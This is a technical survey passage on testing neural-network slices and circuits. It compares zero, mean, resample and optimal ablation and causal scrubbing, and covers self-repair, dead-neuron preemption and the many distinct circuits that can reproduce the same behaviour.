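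Adding neurons to a slice cannot break it if the slice has to pass under every input in the region and every replacement value that the region can produce, in any combination. The proof then already covers the case where an extra neuron keeps its true value. Under the same condition, the smallest sufficient slice is the smallest set that shares at least one neuron with every blocking set, where a blocking set is a set of neurons whose removal from the full network breaks the guarantee.

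In the earlier max network, the only blocking set is {a, b}, so a slice needs only one of the two neurons, and either will do. In the min network, {a} and {b} are both blocking sets, so a slice needs both neurons. Removal tests on enough different sets would therefore determine the smallest slice that passes the keeping test. Hadad and colleagues applied this to 50 MNIST images, one at a time, using blocking sets of up to three neurons. This gave them a lower limit on the size of any sufficient slice, and in some cases their deletion procedure had already found a slice of that size.

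A proof that a set is blocking shows that removing the set causes too large an error for at least one input and one choice of replacement values, not that the behaviour disappears in general. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) uses a similar definition for language models, where a connection in a circuit is necessary if zeroing it changes the circuit's answer on at least one input. The test compares the circuit with and without the connection, so the full model may still contain another route that does the same job.

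Somani's proofs cover a finite list of inputs instead of a continuous region. The smaller experiments use a transformer with about 8,000 parameters and two tasks, closing a quotation with the matching quote mark and closing a bracket with the matching bracket. Each task has 128 possible inputs. The circuit for quotes has three connections and the one for brackets has six, and a solver confirmed that both circuits give the right answer on every input. As Somani notes, running all 128 inputs would have shown the same thing. The solver proves more than running inputs could when it shows that the answer stays the same under every small change to the numbers just before the output layer, since there are infinitely many such changes.

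The larger experiment involves a model the size of GPT-2 small and a circuit with three connections that holds on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. To get this result, Somani had to train the model with simpler attention and activation functions, remove its normalisation layers, and replace some attention heads with short programs, so the proof is about this altered model. Earlier attempts to find a small circuit in the model and then verify it failed because the circuits were nearly exact but made mistakes outside the data used to extract them. An exact circuit for the bracket task needed all 144 attention heads. A sampled test with a 99% pass mark would have accepted many of the circuits that the solver rejected, which would be fine for some purposes.

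Each connection in the quote circuit was necessary on 640 of the 1,280 prompts, exactly half, as we would expect if the circuit always gave the same quote mark without that connection. So here too, about half of the answers would stay right after the removal, and a completeness score that doesn't subtract m(empty) would make the connection look half as important as it is.

Proofs of this kind so far exist only for small or specially built networks. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) gives the same assessment of the field, which includes work that uses an explanation of a model to prove a lower limit on its accuracy. The 31-neuron MNIST network has 10,479 parameters, and ResNet18, which NNSlicer handled in 2020, has about a thousand times as many.

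Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, reach larger models by proving something else. Their question is whether a circuit would have come out differently if someone had chosen slightly different example inputs. They delete examples at random, run any circuit-finding method on what remains, and repeat this many times. A component goes into the circuit if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs, stays out if it is absent from more than τ of them, and is otherwise left undecided. With high statistical confidence, each decision would then be the same for any dataset that differs by up to r insertions, deletions or substitutions, where

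r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(probability of deleting an example), rounded down.

For instance, if each run deletes 90% of the examples and τ is 0.95, r is 5. The method doesn't depend on how the circuit-finding procedure works, so it can be used on any model the procedure can handle. Anani and colleagues applied it to ResNet-50, ResNet-101, a vision transformer and GPT-2 small. The guarantee covers which components belong to the circuit, but a procedure that reliably returned the same wrong neurons would receive the same certificate. They could only measure on samples whether the circuit suffices, though their circuits were up to 56% more accurate than the uncertified ones.

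## What it means to remove a neuron

Both tests leave the experimenter to choose the number that replaces an ablated activation, and that choice can reverse the verdict on a slice.

Suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 to the output, an average activation of 5 over some dataset, and an activation of 5.2 on one image. On that image, zero ablation lowers the output by 5.2, while mean ablation lowers it by only 0.2. Resample ablation replaces the activation with the neuron's activation on another image. If that activation is 4.6, the output falls by 0.6, but the result depends on which image is used. The neuron looks very important under zero ablation and almost irrelevant under mean ablation. Both measurements are correct, because zero ablation measures the effect of the neuron's whole activation and mean ablation measures only the effect of its difference from the average.

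| Ablation | What replaces the activation | Effect on the output here | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −5.2 | What does the neuron's whole signal contribute, including the part that is the same for every input? |
| Mean | Its average over a dataset | −0.2 | What does the difference between this input and a typical one contribute? |
| Resample | Its value on another input | −0.6 | Does it matter which input the value came from? |
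| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage over a dataset | −0.2, if damage means squared error | How well could the rest of the network do with no information from this neuron? |
| Causal scrubbing | Its value on another input that an explanation treats as equivalent | Depends on the explanation | Does the explanation say correctly what matters about the activation? |

All of these except zero ablation depend on a dataset, which has to be broader than the slicing criterion. If the dataset is only the image being explained, the neuron's average is its value on that image, and mean ablation does nothing. If the dataset contains only trucks, a neuron that detects wheels will have a high average, so its "ablated" value still indicates wheels.

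### Slicing methods and the tests that suit them

NNSlicer scores a neuron by how much its activation differs from its average over the training set, so a neuron at its average counts as contributing nothing. Tests of slices usually set removed neurons to zero instead, as Xie and colleagues did with critical decision paths and Hadad and colleagues did in their main proofs.

The three-input unit from NNSlicer's worked example shows the mismatch. NNSlicer discarded the third input. Setting that input to its average barely changes the unit's value of 7.1, but setting it to zero lowers the value to 5.0. A keeping test that uses zeros would therefore give the slice a lower score for omitting a steady signal that NNSlicer is not designed to include.

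Zero ablation is a better match for the critical decision paths, because layer-wise relevance propagation credits an input with its activation times its weight, which is exactly what zero ablation removes from the sum. Comparing the two methods with only one kind of ablation would favour the method whose definition of a removed neuron matches that ablation.

Conversely, NNSlicer may include a dead neuron in the slice because its activation is below its average, but setting that activation to zero can never show that the neuron is necessary, because it is already zero. Mean ablation raises the activation to its average, which may well change the output.

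### The ablation helps to define the behaviour

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) measures how much such choices change the scores of published circuits. Its main case is a circuit in GPT-2 small described in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should continue with "Mary". The score is the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names when everything outside the circuit is ablated, divided by the same gap in the full model. Unlike the faithfulness score, it does not subtract m(empty).

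Wang and colleagues reported 87%, using mean ablation of whole components at particular word positions. Miller and colleagues changed one choice at a time:

- Ablating the connections outside the circuit, instead of whole components, raised the score. With particular word positions, the median went well over 100%, although this version best represents what Wang and colleagues claimed.
- Replacing mean ablation with resample ablation lowered the score, though for connections the difference was not statistically significant.
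- Ablating at every word position also lowered it.
- Computing the percentage for each prompt and then averaging, instead of averaging the logits first, raised it substantially.

Some combinations gave scores below 0%. The score also rose with the number of sentences used to compute the mean, and was higher for sentences that put the repeated name first. Scores on individual prompts varied even more, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model's logit gap on those prompts was close to zero.

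The choice of ablation can change which circuit comes out best, as well as its score. Miller and colleagues showed this on a tiny transformer that was compiled from a program instead of trained, so researchers know how it works. At each position, the program outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection in the transformer carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Resample ablation replaces that information with an identical copy, so the output doesn't change and the connection is left out of the circuit. The connection does belong in the circuit under zero ablation, because the transformer fails when that information is removed.

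An earlier evaluation scored three circuit-finding algorithms against the circuit implied by zero ablation, even though all three used or approximated resample ablation. None fully recovered that circuit. Miller and colleagues adjusted two of the algorithms to work on connections, then scored all three against the circuit implied by resample ablation, which each recovered perfectly.

Which circuit is right depends on whether working out the position counts as part of the task, and the right slice for "truck" depends on a similar choice. Under zero ablation, a sufficient slice has to include everything needed to produce the label, such as edge detectors that respond about equally to every photograph. Under mean ablation, it needs only what distinguishes this photograph from the others. Both are reasonable things to measure, but readers can't interpret a faithfulness score without knowing which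 one the experimenter measured.

### States the network never met in training

The usual objection to ablation is that it puts a network into states that training never prepared it for. Suppose the neuron with an average of 5 never fell below 4.1 during training, and a later neuron computes ReLU(4 − x), where x is the first neuron's activation. The later neuron therefore had an activation of 0 on every training input. Zero-ablating the first neuron raises the later one's activation to 4. If the later neuron's weight to the output is 2, it adds 8, while removing the first neuron's direct contribution subtracts 5.2. The output rises by 2.8, and the experimenter might conclude that the first neuron had been reducing the output.

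*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls the two effects deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information that the activation carried about the input. Spoofing is the introduction of false information, which makes the network treat the input as a different one or as something unlike any training input. An experimenter studying a neuron's importance wants to measure only deletion.

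Mean ablation can also spoof. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 on nine inputs out of ten and 10 on the tenth, and the next layer registers a detection whenever the activation is above 0.5. The mean is 1, a value that never occurs, so mean ablation produces a detection on every input and is wrong on 90% of them. Resample ablation is wrong 18% of the time, when the borrowed and true values differ. Zero ablation is wrong on only 10% of inputs, and no other constant does better.

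Optimal ablation looks for the constant that minimises the average difference between the ablated model's predictions and the original model's predictions over a dataset, with the rest of the model held fixed. Li and Janson find it by gradient descent, starting from the mean. No other replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage on average. Resampling, for instance, picks a constant at random each time, and every constant does at least as much average damage as the best one. Since all these methods delete the same information, any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation must come from spoofing.

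Li and Janson ablated the attention heads and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 small one at a time on the task with the two names, and the other methods did much more damage than optimal ablation. For the median component, the damage under optimal ablation was 11% of the damage under zero ablation, 33% of that under mean ablation and 18% of that under resample ablation. The choice of method also changed how the components ranked by damage. As a reference, they replaced each component's value with its value on the same sentence with different names, a careful form of resampling that is hard to set up for most behaviours. The rank correlation with this reference was 0.91 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.59 for zero ablation.

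The kind of ablation also affected how good whole circuits looked. For each kind, Li and Janson searched for the best circuit with 1,000 connections. The best circuit under optimal ablation did 62% less damage than the best under mean ablation and 88% less than the best under resample ablation. Small circuits that had looked inadequate under other methods were fairly good when measured with optimal ablation.

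Less damage doesn't always mean a more accurate measurement, though. An optimal constant carries no information about which input the network received, but it can carry information about the dataset. If every image is a truck, gradient descent can find constants that push every output towards "truck", so the complement helps the slice when it should contribute nothing. For a single image, the best constant is the neuron's own activation, which does no damage. The dataset must therefore include inputs with different answers.

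Limited compute leads to further compromises. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate parts of language models, trains the constant for each component in advance, for up to 1,000 steps, and then uses it throughout the search for a circuit. Li and Janson train the constants together with the circuit, because the best constant for one component depends on which others are ablated. A constant trained while the rest of the model was intact may be a poor choice once most of the model has been ablated.

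### Retraining after removal

A different reply to the objection is to make the strange states familiar. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) did this for pixels in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, with a procedure they called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They wanted to compare methods that rank the pixels of an image by importance. Simply greying out the top-ranked pixels would show a classifier images unlike any it had seen, so a fall in accuracy might come from the greyness instead of the lost information. ROAR works as follows:

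1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the method under test.
2. Replace a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A better ranking should cause a bigger fall.

Retraining made a large difference. On ImageNet, a classifier retrained on images with 90% of their pixels removed at random still reached about 63% accuracy, compared with about 77% on intact images. Several popular methods for ranking pixels did no better than a random ranking.

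But ROAR measures a new network. If two patches of an image both reveal the label and the original classifier relied on only one, removing that patch and retraining may not reduce accuracy, since the new classifier can learn to use the other. A fall in accuracy therefore means that the removed pixels held information the rest of the image lacked. If accuracy does not fall, we learn little about what the original classifier used. The retrained classifier can also learn from the shape of the grey area, which may reveal the class.

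The same shift happens if someone deletes a slice from a network and retrains the rest. The experiment then tests whether a network could learn the behaviour without those neurons, and a large network usually could. It therefore doesn't show which neurons produced a particular "truck" output. Retraining is the right test for Zhang and colleagues' scheme, which protects a model by hiding its most important weights, because a thief with some data can retrain.

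Optimal ablation is between the two extremes because it trains only the replacement value. Methods closer to retraining remove more of the spoofing, but they also give the ablated network more freedom to solve the task in a way the original did not.

### Causal scrubbing, and whether the mean is good enough

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues proposed a stricter test in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). It starts from an explanation of what each part of a network does, and replaces activations with others that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. If a neuron is irrelevant under the explanation, the test can replace its activation with its value on any other input. If the neuron matters only by being above some level when a variable holds a string, the test can use any value above that level from another input where the variable holds a string. The more of its performance the network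 keeps, the better the explanation holds up.

A slice claims only that the neurons outside it are irrelevant. It doesn't say what the neurons inside represent, so the test reduces to resample ablation of the neurons outside. This is still harder to pass than mean ablation. Suppose that a slice contributes 1 to the gap between the right answer and the wrong one. Outside the slice, one neuron adds 2 on half of the inputs and subtracts 2 on the other half, and another neuron always cancels it. Mean ablation sets both to 0, and the slice gives the right answer every time. If the experimenter draws the two values from different inputs, they cancel only half the time, and a quarter of the answers come out wrong, with a gap of −3. Mean ablation hides the full network's reliance on the cancellation.

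Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, nevertheless defend replacing removed parts with their mean values. They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes circuits easier to find and read. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a target level of performance when every other part was fixed at its average over the training data. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. At equal overall quality, circuits in the sparse model were about a sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary one.

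Chan and colleagues raised three objections to mean ablation: it can put the model into unfamiliar states, its effect on measured performance is unpredictable, and it removes variation that the model may depend on. Gao and colleagues answer that unfamiliar states matter only if the circuit depends on the ablated parts, and that such states should hurt performance much more often than help it. They think the unpredictability adds noise but is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. To address the third objection, they also ran the removal test, in which ablating the few nodes in the circuit severely damaged performance.

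They conclude that the loss from using means is "not so bad". They also say that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing, and that full confidence will need some variant of it. In early experiments, they found the resampling condition alone much harder to satisfy. Their defence therefore supports using means only as a convenient first test, and it comes from unusual models in which little else can interfere with a circuit.

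The weakest step in this argument is the assumption that unfamiliar states rarely improve the model's performance. Miller and colleagues found scores above 100%, which means that ablation made the model favour the right answer more strongly than before. A search through very many candidate circuits will also tend to select those that happen to benefit from ablation in this way. Removing the circuit doesn't rule this out, because a circuit can be necessary and still owe part of its performance in isolation to the average values substituted for the rest of the model.

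Gao and colleagues give a better argument against the usual form of activation patching, which swaps in activations from a closely matched input. One of their tasks is to predict whether ".add" or "+=" follows a variable's name, depending on whether the variable is a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same name, so swapping activations between them doesn't disturb the part of the model that copies the name. That part therefore looks irrelevant, although the model can't do the task without it. In their early experiments, patching gave better scores but less satisfying circuits.

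### When the rest of the network compensates

Later layers react to a replacement, and this is a problem even when the replacement is well chosen. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a language model with 7 billion parameters and 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each attention layer's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer while everything else stays the same. Then they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and let the later layers respond.

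At most layers, ablation lowered the logit by less than the layer's direct effect. One would expect it to fall by at least that much, since the ablation might also break something downstream. Ablating layer 18 on one prompt increased the contribution of attention layer 20. Late feed-forward layers that normally lower the preferred answer's logit also lowered it less. At the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of what the ablation had removed. Earlier researchers had suspected that such compensation came from dropout, which switches off random units during training and so encourages backups, but this model was trained without dropout.

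McGrath and colleagues give a toy model of such self-repair. The output is x plus a backup, and x normally equals the input u. The backup contributes 0 while x equals u, and u otherwise. If we set x to 0, the output is still u. The slice {x} therefore has a completeness score of 1, the worst result for a slice that should be necessary, even though x had supplied the entire output. In the earlier max network, both neurons carry the answer all along, but here the backup does nothing until the experimenter changes x, so the removal test is misleading about what the network used.

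Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair when they ablated single attention heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. If a head directly adds 0.5 to a logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. The amount varied greatly from word to word and sometimes exceeded the head's direct effect, so that removing the head improved the prediction.

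Part of the repair needs no backup at all. Before the output, a transformer divides its activations by a scaling factor that grows with their overall size, an operation called layer normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the activations smaller, so the model divides by less, and everything that remains counts for more. If the factor falls from S to S′, the head's direct effect changes by ΔD, and nothing else responds, then

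change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × ΔD.

With an original logit of 10, a ratio S/S′ of 1.02 and a ΔD of −0.5, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51, or −0.31. The 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the head's effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that such changes in scale account for perhaps 30% of self-repair.

The effect also depends on the kind of ablation. When one head was ablated on the words where it contributed most, the scaling factor fell in 91% of cases under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head could raise the logit of the correct word even when the head had been supporting that word.

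Compensation may partly be a by-product of how transformers normally work. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what each layer adds to a model's running total with what the next layer adds. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the two additions tended to point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. This tendency emerged during training, and interventions showed that a layer adjusts the strength of its correction to the strength of the layer before it. Ablating a layer should therefore leave the next one with less to correct, so the measured effect should be smaller than the layer's own contribution. GPT-2 lacks this pattern but is the source of much of the evidence on ablation methods, so the errors may differ in size in newer models.

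Self-repair undermines any procedure that tests neurons one at a time, and so does simple redundancy. Kadem and Zheng (2026) describe redundancy in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, where each of two interchangeable components looks unimportant when tested alone. When Xie and colleagues masked one fifth of a path in their twelve-layer classifier, the other fifths may already have been performing the same function or may have taken it over, and the experiment doesn't show which.

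Backup neurons distort the keeping test less, because it ablates any that lie outside the slice. The removal test leaves those backups intact, so a slice that did produce the output may score badly. An experimenter can add the backups to the slice and ablate the whole enlarged slice, which makes it necessary but larger than the set of neurons the network used on that input. Alternatively, they can hold all later activations at their original values during the ablation so that later neurons can't compensate. This isolates a neuron's direct effect but also blocks its usual effects through later layers, so an early neuron may appear to do nothing.

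## Different sets of neurons can give the same output

Backup neurons can make a slice look less necessary than it was. They can also make the wrong slice look sufficient, because ablating the neurons outside the slice may activate neurons that were inactive in the original run.

### A slice built on a dead neuron

Take a network with one input, x, and four neurons:

a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(x), p = ReLU(b), q = ReLU(a − b).

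The output is p + q. When x is 1, a and b are both 1, so p is 1 and q is 0. The output is 1, and all of it comes through b and p.

Suppose a slicing method returns {a, q}. The keeping test sets b and p to zero. Nothing now cancels a, so q rises to 1 and the output is still 1. The slice gets a faithfulness score of 1, even though q was inactive when the full network ran.

Testing more inputs won't expose the mistake. The full network and the slice both output ReLU(x) for every x, so the slice would pass even formal verification over a region of inputs. Mean ablation may not expose it either. If b and p average 0.5 over the dataset, fixing them at that value makes q 0.5, and the output is again 1.

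| Neurons kept | a | b | p | q | Output | Output when these neurons are ablated instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| b, p | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a, q | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a, p, q | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The removal test gives both {a, q} and {b, p} the worst possible completeness score, 1, because each pair can replace the other. The two tests therefore don't distinguish the slice that the network used from one it didn't use. Adding p to {a, q} produces a slice that scores perfectly on both tests, although it leaves out b.

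The slices differ in whether their neurons keep the activations they have in the full network. When we keep only b and p, both activations stay the same, but when we keep only a and q, q changes from 0 to 1. Comparing the kept neurons' activations before and after the ablation takes almost no extra computation, since the keeping test already computes them. Six of the sixteen subsets of these neurons reproduce the output. Two of them fail this check, and the remaining four all contain b and p.

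Ablating the neurons one at a time would also mislead us. Ablating b alone leaves the output at 1, because q takes over from p. Ablating p alone lowers the output to 0, because b still cancels a. So the output depends on p, and p depends on b, but the output doesn't depend on b. Mueller (2024) illustrates the same pattern in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* with a hiker who ducks when he sees a boulder rolling towards him. He survives because he ducked, and he ducked because of the boulder, but he would also have survived without the boulder. Mueller expects this pattern to be normal in neural networks, because many routes connect any two neurons in distant layers.

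Philosophers call the situation in our network preemption, in which one cause produces the effect and blocks another that would have produced it. In overdetermination, several sufficient causes act at once. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) defines both terms with structural equations, which, like the four above, compute each variable from earlier ones. The distinction matters for slicing because preemption leaves only one reasonable answer to the question of what produced the output, while under overdetermination each cause is a reasonable answer.

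### Pruning for a critical pathway

NNSlicer would avoid the mistake in this example. The activation of q is 0 on every input, so it never differs from its average, and NNSlicer assigns q no contribution. The risk is greater for methods that search directly for a small set of neurons that preserves the output.

*Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2021) calls the goal of such a search the pruning objective. Each neuron gets a mask value of 1, which keeps it, or 0, which sets its activation to zero. For a given input, the goal is to find the mask that keeps at most κ neurons and brings the output as close as possible to the original.

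To show that a solution can be irrelevant to the original computation, Khakzar and colleagues wrote a deliberately misleading greedy algorithm:

1. Score each neuron by its activation times the gradient of the output with respect to that activation, ignoring the sign. This approximates the effect of setting the neuron to zero.
2. Remove the neurons with the lowest scores, but skip any whose score is exactly zero.
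3. Recompute the scores in the pruned network, and repeat until only κ neurons remain.

The second step protects dead neurons because their score is zero, whereas an ordinary pruning algorithm would remove them first. As active neurons are removed, some dead ones become active and produce the output in their place. Khakzar and colleagues ran the algorithm on the VGG-16 classifier with 1,000 ImageNet images, keeping 10% of the neurons each time. About 69% of the kept neurons had been dead in the original run.

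This result shows what the objective permits. It doesn't show what pruning usually does, since no one would normally protect dead neurons. Distillation-guided routing, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2018, is better evidence about practice because they designed it to find the paths that matter. It replaces the mask with a gate for each neuron, which can be any number from zero upwards and multiplies the neuron's activation. Gradient descent adjusts the gates to minimise

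difference from the original output + γ × (sum of the gates),

where the second term pushes most gates to zero and γ sets how hard it pushes. A gate of 0.4 weakens a neuron and a gate of 1.5 amplifies it, so the gated network is not strictly a slice. Wang and colleagues reported that they could cut about 87% of VGG-16 on ImageNet without changing the prediction.

The outcome depends on the gates' initial values. Wang and colleagues set every gate to 1 and didn't discuss the choice. Khakzar and colleagues found that, with those initial values, about 8% of the neurons in the selected 10% were originally dead. When they used random initial values between 0 and 1, the paths moved further from the originally active neurons. A likely reason is that gates of 1 start the search in the network's original state, where dead neurons are still dead, while random gates disturb the balance between neurons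 before the search begins.

Both percentages need a baseline, because a random tenth of the network would also contain dead neurons, in proportion to how common they are on a typical image. The percentages also don't count neurons that were active all along but whose activations changed greatly under pruning, which may be just as misleading.

### Choosing neurons by contribution

Khakzar and colleagues propose scoring every neuron once, in the intact network, and keeping those with the highest scores. One version uses activation times gradient, the same formula as the misleading algorithm. That algorithm therefore went wrong because it protected dead neurons and recomputed the scores in a network that pruning had already altered, not because of its formula.

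A second version approximates each neuron's Shapley value, which is the average change in the output from adding the neuron to each possible group of other neurons in its layer. The approximation uses integrated gradients, which averages gradients as the activations grow from zero to their actual values. Both versions give dead neurons a score of zero by design, so the absence of dead neurons from the selected paths is not evidence that the paths are right.

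In one test, Khakzar and colleagues generated an image that makes the network's response as large as possible while only the selected path is available. For a photograph of figs, with 98% of the neurons removed, the paths chosen by contribution produced an image of figs. Most of the pruned paths produced something like noise, but the one from routing with gates that started at 1 did not. They also looked at the top neuron of each path in the last convolutional layer for a photograph of a bird. The contribution methods picked a neuron that responds to the bird's eye, routing from 1 picked one that responds to feathers, and the other methods picked neurons unrelated to the picture. These are individual examples judged by eye, though they agree with the counts of dead neurons.

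The other tests are quantitative but less direct. Khakzar and colleagues fix every neuron outside the path at its original activation, and prove that the resulting network is linear in a small region around the image. Its gradient gives each pixel an importance score. The maps of these scores changed when the network's weights were randomised, as they should, and did well in a test that removed the least important pixels first.

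They also ran ROAR, the remove-and-retrain benchmark, and summarised each method by the area under its accuracy curve, where lower is better. The integrated-gradients version did far better than integrated gradients applied directly to pixels, and about as well as Grad-CAM, an established way of drawing heatmaps. The three methods scored 0.574, 0.741 and 0.584 on the CIFAR-10 images, and 0.099, 0.242 and 0.096 on a dataset of bird photographs.

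Khakzar and colleagues take this as evidence that the paths are the critical ones. The support is only partial, because they compared their maps with those from other pixel-ranking methods, not with maps drawn from pruned paths. They suggest that scoring neurons may work better than scoring pixels because a neuron responds to a group of related pixels. That advantage could improve the maps even if the path omitted something important. Fixing the neurons outside the path at their original activations guarantees the original output for the original image, so these experiments don't test whether the path alone is enough to produce that output.

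### Whether a dead neuron can matter

The argument against pruned paths depends on a dead neuron contributing nothing to the output. Khakzar and colleagues prove that a dead neuron's Shapley value is zero, because setting the neuron's output to zero leaves the next layer's inputs unchanged.

The conclusion depends on treating zero as the absence of a neuron. Suppose a neuron responds to cats, has an average activation of 3, and has a weight of −2 to the "truck" logit. On a photograph of a truck its activation is 0, so the logit is 6 higher than it would be at the neuron's average activation. Mean ablation and NNSlicer would both detect this effect, but zero ablation would not. As Mueller notes, researchers generally don't consider zero ablation principled unless zero is the unit's default value. Zero may be a reasonable default for a neuron that is inactive on most images, but not for this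 one.

The proof also considers only groups of neurons within one layer, with the earlier layers intact. In our four-neuron network, q is then always 0, so its Shapley value is 0. If we also considered groups that span layers, adding q to {a} would raise the output from 0 to 1, and q's Shapley value would be positive.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *What is Missing?* that classifiers often use the absence of a feature as evidence. An Irish setter looks much like a Sussex spaniel, so a classifier can gain confidence in "Irish setter" from the lack of a spaniel's snout as well as from features of setters. This requires only a negative weight from a neuron that detects the snout and some other source of positive input. When the snout is missing, its detector is inactive and doesn't reduce the positive input.

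Methods that highlight pixels cannot show this directly, because the relevant feature isn't in the picture. Hesse and colleagues instead compute the importance scores for "Irish setter" on images of other classes, where the snout appears and counts against the label. They also search for inputs that minimise a neuron's total before its activation function. Their work concerns single neurons and pixels, but by the same reasoning, a slice that explains why the classifier chose "Irish setter" over "Sussex spaniel" should arguably include the inactive snout detector.

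So being dead shouldn't disqualify a neuron. The snout detector matters because its activation is 0, and that activation stays 0 when we keep the neuron in a slice. In the slice {a, q}, q produces the output only because its activation changes to 1. The check on activations from the first example accepts the snout detector and rejects q, so it is a better criterion than the share of dead neurons. In a real network, the check needs some tolerance, because ablating the complement will shift almost every remaining activation a little.

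### Counting the circuits that fit

In a small enough network, one can list every subset of neurons that reproduces the behaviour. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* to find out whether explanations of networks are identifiable. A statistical model is identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely. By analogy, a method of explanation is identifiable if only one explanation meets its criteria.

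Their first network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output, and it computes exclusive or (XOR). They listed every circuit, ran each one with all other neurons and connections removed, and found 85 that gave the right answer on all the test data. They then interpreted each circuit by assigning each neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

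They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two ways of computing XOR from simpler gates and looking for groups of neurons that behaved like the intermediate steps, including when they intervened on those steps. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether.

In networks trained on simple logic functions, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, even though the search covered only the sparser circuits. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity.

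They couldn't list every circuit in a larger network, so they examined part of one. They trained a classifier to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, which have only ten neurons including the final output. Each of these circuits, combined with all of the earlier layers, is a valid circuit for the complete classifier, which therefore has at least 3,209.

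These counts overstate the disagreement that a user of slices would face. Most of the 45,500 are different interpretations of the same circuits, and a slice doesn't assign meanings to its neurons. The 85 circuits may not all be meaningfully different either, because adding an irrelevant connection to a valid circuit gives another valid circuit, which is also counted. Counting only the smallest valid circuits would be more informative, but Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the sparsest circuits did not narrow the choice to one in their experiments.

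### The same problem in language models

Similar results now exist for trained language models as well as toy networks. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2 on the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John". They found one circuit by optimisation, then searched for another with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each under 4% of the total, and shared only 96. Each circuit chose the right name on every prompt when all other connections carried zeros. In 20 searches without the penalty, 6,560 connections appeared in at least one circuit, but only 20 appeared in all of them.

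Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has several mechanisms for the task active at the same time, rather than backups that switch on after damage. Their test can't establish this, because each circuit ran with more than 96% of the connections ablated, and the slice {a, q} also works under those conditions even though it wasn't active before the ablation.

One of their own results supports this. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections in place, but the model's accuracy falls to 46%, about the same as guessing. If the second circuit were an independent working mechanism, accuracy should have fallen less. Either the 96 shared connections are essential to both circuits, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched off.

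The shared part may be essential. Chen and colleagues found that just 11 connections shared by different circuits still gave the right name more than 90% of the time. But they don't regard them as an indispensable core, partly because when they treated the two orders of the names as separate tasks, they could find good circuits without the three most important of these connections. Whether a core is indispensable depends on the slicing criterion, and a slice for one kind of prompt may not need connections that a broader slice needs.

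*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also found a shared core. It examined 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence in five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The researchers used prompts with words from different frequency ranges, from common to rare, and searched three times in each condition. Although the circuits looked specialised for common or rare words, connections found with one range also helped on the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections common to most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between ranges also gave no sign of different computations. The same tests did detect a difference in small transformers trained to use two separate rules, so the tests can find distinct mechanisms.

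This suggests that many differences between circuits arise by chance during the search. A method that deletes connections one at a time has to choose between connections that do the same job, and a slight difference in the data can change which one it keeps. However, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that its alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so researchers have to test each pair of circuits for equivalence.

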